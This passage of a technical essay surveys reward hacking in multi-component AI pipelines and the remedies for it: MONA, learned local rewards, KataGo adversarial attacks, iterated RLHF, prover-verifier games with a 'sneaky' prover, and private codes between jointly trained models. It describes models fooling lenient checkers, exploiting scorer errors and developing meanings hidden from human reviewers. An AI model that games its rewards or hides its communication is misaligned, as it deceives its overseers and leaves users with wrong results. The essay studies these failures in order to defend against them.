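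Filan (2025) questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. Filan argued that a trivial test is still correct, so a rater that checks only correctness would give it full marks. MONA removes the extra reward for writing trivial tests, but then nothing rewards the model for writing better ones. Lindner replied that the model doesn't tend to write trivial tests at first, and that the rater probably favoured thorough tests although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

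The comparison still holds because ordinary training used the same rater, and there the model did learn to write trivial tests. But MONA's success depended partly on the model's initial tendencies and the rater's unstated preferences. If an approver rates an exploit's first step as highly as honest work, the module may still take that step by chance.

A simple grid game gives clearer evidence about incentives. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers wanted it to push in only one, and based the approval on how well a player who did this would do from each position. Training with MONA removed the camera-blocking habit even when the agent initially always blocked the camera, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the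 exploit.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the MONA researchers' results for this game by analysing the data they had released. Ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. This is only a partial replication because Heath did not repeat the full training runs.

Heath also replaced the perfect approval with simple learned classifiers that predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour or the exploit. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath acknowledges that it may not have learned enough to carry out the exploit. Most of the results also come from single runs, so they are weak evidence about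 whether a learned approver is safe.

### Learned local rewards

An approver has to judge what will be useful downstream, and a model could be trained to do this. Optimas, by Wu and colleagues, does so by learning a separate local reward for each component of a larger system.

To train a local reward, they sample two outputs from the component and compare their average final scores over repeated downstream runs. If $y^+$ is the output with the higher average and $y^-$ the other, they train a language model to give each output a score $r$ by minimising

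$$-\ln\sigma\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right),$$

where $x$ is the component's input and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is small when the model confidently ranks the better output higher. They can then improve the component against its local reward with far fewer runs of the whole system. Whenever they change a component, they collect new pairs and update the local rewards.

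Across five systems, the final results averaged 11.92% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best alternative method for each system. In a system that recommends products, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 24.2%. The process took the equivalent of about 313 full runs, of which 120 provided the first training pairs, 100 the later ones, and 93 tested proposed changes.

This saves computation but doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate downstream components. The local reward predicts the final score, so if an output would raise that score by making a downstream model err, an accurate local reward will be high for that output. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximising an ideal local reward gives the same solution as maximising the final score, so such a reward would also favour any exploit that raises that score.

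The same problem can affect MONA if its overseer relies on a very good predictor. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that estimates the reward each loan summary will earn. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it. An overseer should therefore predict how useful an output will be for the intended task, which can differ from the reward it will earn.

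In practice, local rewards also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues' local rewards agreed with the final score on 78.0% of output pairs on average, but on only 65.3% in a medical system. A module that maximises such a reward can exploit these errors. The local reward is itself a learned scorer, so it needs the same kind of audit as any other.

The researchers tested one local reward by varying how many documents a search component retrieved.

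| Documents retrieved | Local reward | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.570 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.365 |
| 25 | 0.512 | 0.347 |

The local reward was marginally higher for 5 documents than for 10, so choosing the number of documents by local reward would have done little harm. But going from 1 document to 3 raised the local reward by about a third while the final score fell slightly. That fall may be noise, but it shows how a component could appear to improve without helping the system.

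In the same question-answering system, a local reward also learned to favour short answers, and the optimised prompt included an instruction to keep them short. Short answers suited the final score, which measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer, but they would not help users who wanted an explanation.

Optimas limits the damage by making small changes to each component and accepting a change only if it improves the final score on a validation set. But this set has just 20 inputs. If the old and new versions of the recommendation system were equally good, each with an accuracy of 24% and independent errors, the new version would still score higher about 43% of the time. Even a much larger set wouldn't reveal an exploit that raises the final score itself.

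### Removing an exploit and losing an adaptation

Suppose the tax advisor can write three kinds of advice. The first explains the relevant rules. The second also tells the frozen model to do its arithmetic in small steps, which helps because this model makes mistakes on long sums. The third leads the model to phrase its answers so that a lenient checker accepts wrong figures. An approver reads the advice and scores it from 0 to 1 without seeing the result.

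| Advice | Answers the checker accepts | Correct answers | Approval, if the approver doesn't know about the slips | Approval, if the approver knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 60% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rules and small steps | 75% | 75% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wording that fools the checker | 90% | 55% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the checker's marks are the reward, training favours the wording that fools the checker, and only 55% of the answers are correct. Freezing the larger model doesn't change this. If approval is the reward and the approver doesn't know about the slips, training favours the rules alone. This removes the exploit and raises accuracy to 60%, but it also loses the instruction that would have raised it to 75%, because the approver sees that instruction as clutter and training no longer provides any evidence that the instruction works.

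An approver who knows about the frozen model's slips recovers the lost accuracy. Developers can safely inform the approver by testing the frozen model on their own questions before training and sharing the results. The approval then reflects the model's general weaknesses but doesn't depend on what happened after any particular piece of advice.

A mixed reward could also work. Suppose the reward is the uninformed approver's score plus $w$ times the share of answers that the checker accepts. The small-steps advice beats the rules alone if

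$$0.6+0.75w>0.7+0.6w,$$

which means $w>0.67$. The exploit takes over once

$$0.2+0.9w>0.6+0.75w,$$

which means $w>2.67$. Any weight between these values gives the best result. But if the approver gave the exploit 0.5 instead of 0.2, no weight would make the small-steps advice the winner. A developer can't know whether a suitable weight exists without measuring how many answers are really correct.

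### What the approver has to foresee

The loan experiment suggests that this loss of coordination can be large. A frozen decision-maker given the MONA model's summaries earned only about half as much reward as the MONA model earned by making the decisions itself. The MONA model had learned both to write neutral summaries and to make good decisions from them. A frozen decision-maker can't learn to use the summaries, and MONA doesn't reward the summary-writer for adapting to it, so only the approver can make the two components work well together.

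Judging which outputs will help a downstream component is difficult. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, released in 2024, 20 examples and asked it to predict which of two outputs would lead to a better final score. It was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A newer model or a human expert might do better, but we can't assume an approver knows what helps a downstream component just because it can read the message.

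In theory, a good enough approver removes the loss in performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible behaviour, MONA finds that behaviour. If it equals the later reward an expert would get, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But success in both proofs means getting a high specified reward, so they are reassuring only if that reward reflects what the designer wants.

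MONA will tend to miss good strategies that the approver doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. An approver would probably have rejected it. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because of such drawbacks and because developers could still detect and fix most exploits.

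Developers can also compromise by crediting each action with the rewards of the next few steps. In the grid game, this helped the agent when the approval was noisy, but looking too far ahead brought the exploit back. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could safely look further ahead. Developers usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit needs, so they have to make a cautious guess about how far ahead the agent can look.

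### When a fallible approver is an improvement

One objection is that the approver is another component the module can exploit. Filan illustrated this with an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. In it, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and a person approves it after imagining how the rest will turn out. If the person imagines a good book but the system would go on to write propaganda, the approval rewards the first step of a bad plan before anything bad has happened.

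MONA's own theory allows for this, since the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. Lindner argues that a single step offers fewer ways to deceive an overseer than a long sequence, and that the first step of a multi-step exploit often looks strange. The overseer only has to score that strange step lower than ordinary work, even if it can't work out what the exploit is. This is plausible when the step is blocking a camera, but less so when it is writing a loan summary in a slightly gloomy tone.

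The argument from shorter steps is also weaker for a module that acts only once. The tax advisor writes one message, so an approver has to judge its whole contribution in one step. If the approver is a frozen language model, the pipeline becomes the simplest of the four reward arrangements, in which a frozen scorer's output is the whole reward. This is an improvement only if the new scorer is harder to fool than the combination of model and checker it replaces.

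Whether to reward the module for expert approval instead of the final mark depends mainly on how good the final check is. If a program compares each tax figure with the correct one, the final mark is already accurate, and replacing it with an opinion about the advice would probably make things worse. The case for approval is stronger if the final mark comes from a lenient judge and tax experts can recognise bad advice when they read it. The developer can then monitor the judge's marks for signs of trouble. If they rise while the experts find no improvement in the advice, the module may have accidentally learned to fool the judge.

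## Updating the frozen component or training both

Most of the remedies so far do not change the frozen component's weights. If the component has too many flaws, a developer may prefer to patch it once, retrain it in rounds, or train it alongside the upstream module. An update can block an exploit, but it may also change the reward for every other output.

### Patching one flaw at a time

Researchers have attacked the Go program KataGo, patched it and attacked it again several times. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

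A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker first learned to lure KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly and ended the passing trick. But when they trained an attacker against the patched version, the attacker found another weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. This attacker, which loses to amateurs, won 97% of its games according to FAR.AI, and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move,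 far more than superhuman play requires.

Finding the ring attack took up to a hundred times as much computing power as finding the passing trick. The patch may explain part of the difference, but the new attacker also learned to beat a KataGo that looks ahead, which is harder.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the ring attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first one. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself in training, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions containing such rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further against the new program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games.

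They also trained an attacker from an early version that didn't yet use rings, and it found a new exploit in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The developer added positions from this "gift" attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers then found another ring attack that beat the updated program.

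For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo, using moderate search, usually beat every attacker it had already played, but the next attacker usually found another version of the ring. These versions look only slightly different to people, who can defend against all of them about equally well.

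| Defended version of KataGo | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
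| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The researchers estimate that 64 search steps are enough for superhuman play. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the KataGo it beat. It did worse when KataGo searched more, so the rounds offered some protection, mainly at high search.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat this version too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face the positions it misjudges.

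A developer who patches a frozen component should therefore test it by training a new upstream module against it. Replaying the old exploit is too easy a test, since every defended version of KataGo that played the original attacker did well. The Go results are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary pipeline, because the attacker, unlike an advisor, could win only by exploiting mistakes. Still, the module that Lyu and colleagues trained was not built as an attacker, and it also found a new exploit soon after a patch.

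### Retraining a scorer in rounds

Developers of chat models often retrain the scorer on a schedule instead of waiting for someone to find a flaw. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model (the scorer) learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against the frozen reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats the process with answers from the newly trained language model, so the next reward model learns from the kind of answers that the last one may have scored too highly.

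Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a 410-million-parameter language model. A much larger gold reward model replaced human judges, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In each round, the language model generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these choices and then optimised the language model against it.

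Overoptimisation shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers tried.

They tested several ways of using the old comparisons. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, though the cost of training it grows with every round. Using only the latest 1,000 worked less well but still prevented the collapse at large distances. That is informative, because the first reward model also had 1,000 comparisons. The improvement must therefore have come partly from comparing the right answers, and not just from having more data. (This version had only four training runs, compared with eight for the others.)

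Keeping the old reward models and averaging their scores was no better than using the newest one alone. With larger reward models, taking either the average or the lowest score came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons.

The most robust starting point for the language model in each round was the original model, before any reinforcement learning. When training instead continued from the latest version, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though its reward models were being retrained. Its answers had become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but couldn't restore performance in runs that had overoptimised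 badly.

Restarting training discards both the exploits and any useful skills that the module has learned. The developer then has to repeat the training, which may be worthwhile if the new scorer is much better than the old one.

Retraining the reward model in rounds also doesn't remove the need to limit optimisation. In every round, the proxy and gold scores diverged again once the language model's answers became very different from those in the latest comparisons. The reward model had learned from the previous version's outputs, and the new version went on to produce different ones.

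### When retraining keeps the exploitation going

The upstream module's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from, so retraining can fail to stop the module from exploiting the reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls this loop *alignment collapse*.

Suppose a reward model overrates confident tax advice. Training makes the advisor more confident, experts mark the new advice down, and the developer retrains the reward model. By then, the advisor's weights have shifted towards confident advice. Further training may move the advisor towards something else that the reward model hasn't learned to score accurately, such as long lists of tax rules, and the next correction would again come after the advisor had changed.

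The paper also argues that retraining can reinforce the exploited errors. This seems most plausible when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, because correcting an error in one place can create one in another. In the paper's small experiments, collapse was most likely with such reward models, and larger reward models sometimes greatly improved ordinary iterated RLHF.

The mathematical explanation concerns a missing term. Write $\theta$ for the module's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the reward model's weights after retraining on that module's outputs. If $J$ is the module's average reward, minus any KL penalty, then its full gradient is

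$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi^*}\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The last term captures how the module's outputs will affect its reward by changing the reward model. It has the same form as the term for the discriminator's response to the generator in generative adversarial networks. In iterated RLHF, the module's outputs do change the reward model, but ordinary training omits this term.

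The remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, puts an approximation of this term back. If $r$ is the reward model's score for an output and $U$ its true value, the simplest version adds a multiple of

$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

to the reward. An overrated output loses reward and an underrated one gains some. The adjustment is larger when training on that output would change its score a lot.

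This version requires $U$, which developers normally don't have for each new output. The second version estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If training on an output lowers its score, the old score was probably too high. So the correction is simply

$$r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}},$$

the change in the score between two successive versions of the reward model. (For reward models trained on comparisons, the researchers use a slightly more complicated form.)

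For example, suppose the latest update lowered the score of some confident advice from 7 to 5, while plainer advice stayed at 4.5. The new reward model alone still scores the confident advice higher. If the correction has a weight of 0.5, the confident advice drops to $5+0.5\times(5-7)=4$, below the plainer advice. The method in effect assumes that a score that has just fallen should fall further.

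Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen language model supplied the preferences for training the reward model. After training, another model compared the answers that the systems gave to 817 questions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, ignoring ties |
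|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using known preferences, against ordinary iterated RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using score changes, against ordinary iterated RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version consulted the source of the preferences when choosing answers, and ordinary RLHF didn't, so the first result doesn't isolate the effect of foresight. The second version didn't consult that source, and its advantage was small. The statistical test of that advantage ($p=0.029$) treats the 817 questions as the sample, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

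The full version of the missing term also carries a risk, because it gives the module credit for changing the reward model in ways that raise its own future reward. The researchers argue that this leads to better behaviour, because retraining on accurate judgements will eventually lower the score of an overrated output. But if people are easily fooled by confident advice, their judgements will raise the score of that advice, and a module with foresight will have even more reason to produce it. The practical versions are safer in this respect because they account only for how training on an output would change that output's own score.

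Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds of retraining usually help, which may seem to conflict with alignment collapse. But their best method restarted the language model each round and retrained the reward model on all the data collected so far. When they instead continued from the latest version of the language model, it also failed to recover. Retraining the scorer seems to work best when the module starts each round without what it learned in earlier ones.

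### Training a scorer against deliberate mistakes

Ordinary rounds expose only the errors that the module happens to exploit. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to look for the scorer's errors deliberately. They were responding to a problem they saw when they rewarded a language model only for solving school mathematics problems correctly. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

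The researchers' alternative uses a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how likely they are to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to pretrain. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
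2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover against it, also from its original weights. A prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The two models train on different problems, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The prover's reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role:

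$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A correct solution that scores 2 points above average earns 2 in the helpful role and loses 2 in the sneaky one. Any solution that scores below average loses 1, even if the answer suits the role, so the prover can't do well by being correct but unconvincing.

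The researchers also tried a reward that prioritized the right kind of answer over persuasiveness. It worked less well, possibly because the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

A round ends when the verifier scores the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, because further training against a verifier that can't separate them would be pointless. The incorrect solutions that scored highly then become training examples for the next verifier.

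Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the prover's mistakes became subtler. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained provers. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all these attacks for as long as the researchers ran them. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the last round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

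The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge. By the end, contractors judged them about as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. Contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but the researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

It's unclear whether the same benefit would appear without the two roles. In another version, the prover simply maximised the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, and the next verifier then learned from these failures. This is close to iterated RLHF with known answers. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. (The human test was again a flawed pilot.)

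The method needs a reliable way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It could suit a tax judge if experts had worked out the correct figures for many profiles. It would be harder to use for judging whether advice is sound, because an expert would have to label a sneaky advisor's mistakes.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Prover-verifier training also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution, so that the first wouldn't have to write for the verifier.

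Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver to give correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier and translator train in alternating stages, as before.

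The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the faithful translator answered 56.9% correctly. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so there was almost no tax. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the original method scored only 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the original method lost far less accuracy at OpenAI. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score.

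They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they report that the translations became shorter and more structured. When the solver is wrong, the translation should ideally make the error easy to see, but their reward still gives a convincing translation more points than an unconvincing one. This is because the translator loses 2 points whenever its translation scores below the average of its group of four, and it can never lose that much for an above-average score.

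In this system, freezing the solver protects its accuracy. The solver sits upstream of the translator and isn't trained on the verifier's scores, so training the translator to be convincing can't change the solver's answers. The drawback is that the translator's explanation may not describe how the solver reached them.

### Partners that develop a private code

When a developer trains a receiver together with the module that instructs it, the receiver can learn what the module's odd messages mean. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied this in a reference game like the one with coloured shapes, but with two cartoon scenes, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

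In the most extreme case, both models learned to communicate from scratch. The listener picked the right scene 98% of the time on difficult pairs, while people reading the same messages did no better than chance. A private code like this is easy to detect because the messages aren't English.

The researchers then gave the speaker only true, human-written captions to choose from. When training changed only the listener and the part of the speaker that chose captions, the listener was right 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also changed how both models processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so people had to guess, but the listener still picked the right scene.

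Lazaridou and colleagues call this *pragmatic drift*. The words keep their ordinary meanings, but the speaker and listener attach an extra meaning to them, perhaps that Mike's hat is yellow or that the picture is darker. A reviewer who reads the messages would find nothing wrong with them, and could detect the problem only by comparing the listener's success with a person's.

The researchers also retrained four speakers with a frozen listener, which had learned from human captions chosen to tell the scenes apart. This allows a direct comparison between a learning listener and a frozen one.

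| Speaker | Learning listener: its accuracy | Learning listener: people's accuracy | Fixed listener: its accuracy | Fixed listener: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption-writing model, then trained on the game with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Trained on captions and the game together | 94% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Chooses among a frozen model's captions | 92% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
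| Chooses captions by predicting the listener's choice | 83% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

Freezing the listener reduced the average gap between its accuracy and people's from about 10 percentage points to 6.5, but raised people's accuracy by only about 2 points on average, and one speaker did slightly worse. The remaining gap suggests that speakers also learned to suit the fixed listener in ways that didn't help people. The choice of speaker made a bigger difference than freezing. The two speakers that picked whole captions from a frozen model did best with people in both settings.

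Lewis and colleagues (2017) dealt with the same problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on models that negotiate in English. To keep the language human, they trained one negotiator and kept its partner fixed. A fixed partner can't adopt new meanings for words, but the negotiator in training can still exploit its weaknesses.

### When joint training helps

Joint training can also stop a receiver from depending on exact wording. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a language model that rewrites prompts and an image model that turns prompts into images. One image model trained alone with reinforcement learning scored 0.92 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for, but only 0.81 when another model had reworded the prompts. An image model without reinforcement learning improved from 0.58 to 0.63 with reworded prompts. The image models trained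 alone had apparently learned to respond to the particular wording of their training prompts.

Modern image models also tend to produce nearly the same picture each time they receive the same prompt, so the rewards in a group hardly differ and provide too little to learn from. Rewriting the prompt leads to more varied pictures.

PromptRL trains a prompt-writer and an image model together with GRPO. For each original prompt, it generates a group of images, some from the original wording and some from rewritten versions, and a scorer rates them all. The image model learns from every image, but the prompt-writer learns only from those with rewritten prompts. It gains when its version scores better than the rest of the group, including those from the original wording. The original prompts also keep the image model able to work without the prompt-writer, which makes a private code between the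 two less useful.

The researchers report a GenEval score of 0.97, and say that joint training needed less than half as many generated images as training the image model alone. On an image-editing task, the score rose from 1.19 to 1.43. GenEval and the other main measures also served as rewards in training, so these strong results can't show whether the two models learned to exploit a scorer together. The rewritten prompts also didn't need to be useful to people, whereas a tax advisor's messages might.

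### What the updated component learns from

These cases differ mainly in what the downstream component learns from. In iterated RLHF, new judgements from outside the system correct the reward model. If those judgements are accurate, each update should bring its scores closer to the true outcome. In the game with two scenes, the listener learned from its success with one speaker, so it adapted to that speaker whether or not people could understand what the speaker said.

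Both kinds of update let the downstream component learn from the upstream module, so it could learn to cooperate with the module that exploits it. A frozen component can't do this, although it can still be exploited. Gradient isolation was meant to prevent such learning. PromptRL passes no gradients between its two models, but they still influence each other because each model's reward depends on what the other does. In iterated RLHF, the module influences the next reward model through the data, because its outputs determine which judgements that reward model sees.

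For the tax pipeline, this suggests treating the judge and the larger model differently. The developer can retrain the judge between runs on experts' marks, keep it frozen during each run, and restart the advisor from its original weights. Training the larger model and the advisor together on the checker's marks is riskier. The advisor could learn to write "consider the family's circumstances carefully" whenever a certain deduction applies, and the larger model could learn to apply the deduction when it sees that phrase. People reading the advice then couldn't tell why the tax figures were correct, even if every one of them was.

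A developer who does train both can test for this by mixing old and new versions. Suppose the pipeline's accuracy on new tax profiles is as follows:

| | Old larger model | New larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Old advisor | 65% | 70% |
| New advisor | 68% | 85% |

The new advisor adds 3 points with the old larger model, and the new larger model adds 5 points with the old advisor. Together they add 20, so 12 points appear only when the new models work with each other. The two models may have developed a private code, or the larger model may have learned to follow good advice that it used to ignore. To find out, the developer can give the new larger model advice written by tax experts, and ask people to work out the tax from the new advisor's messages. If both the larger model and the people do well, the two models have probably learned skills that don't depend on each other.
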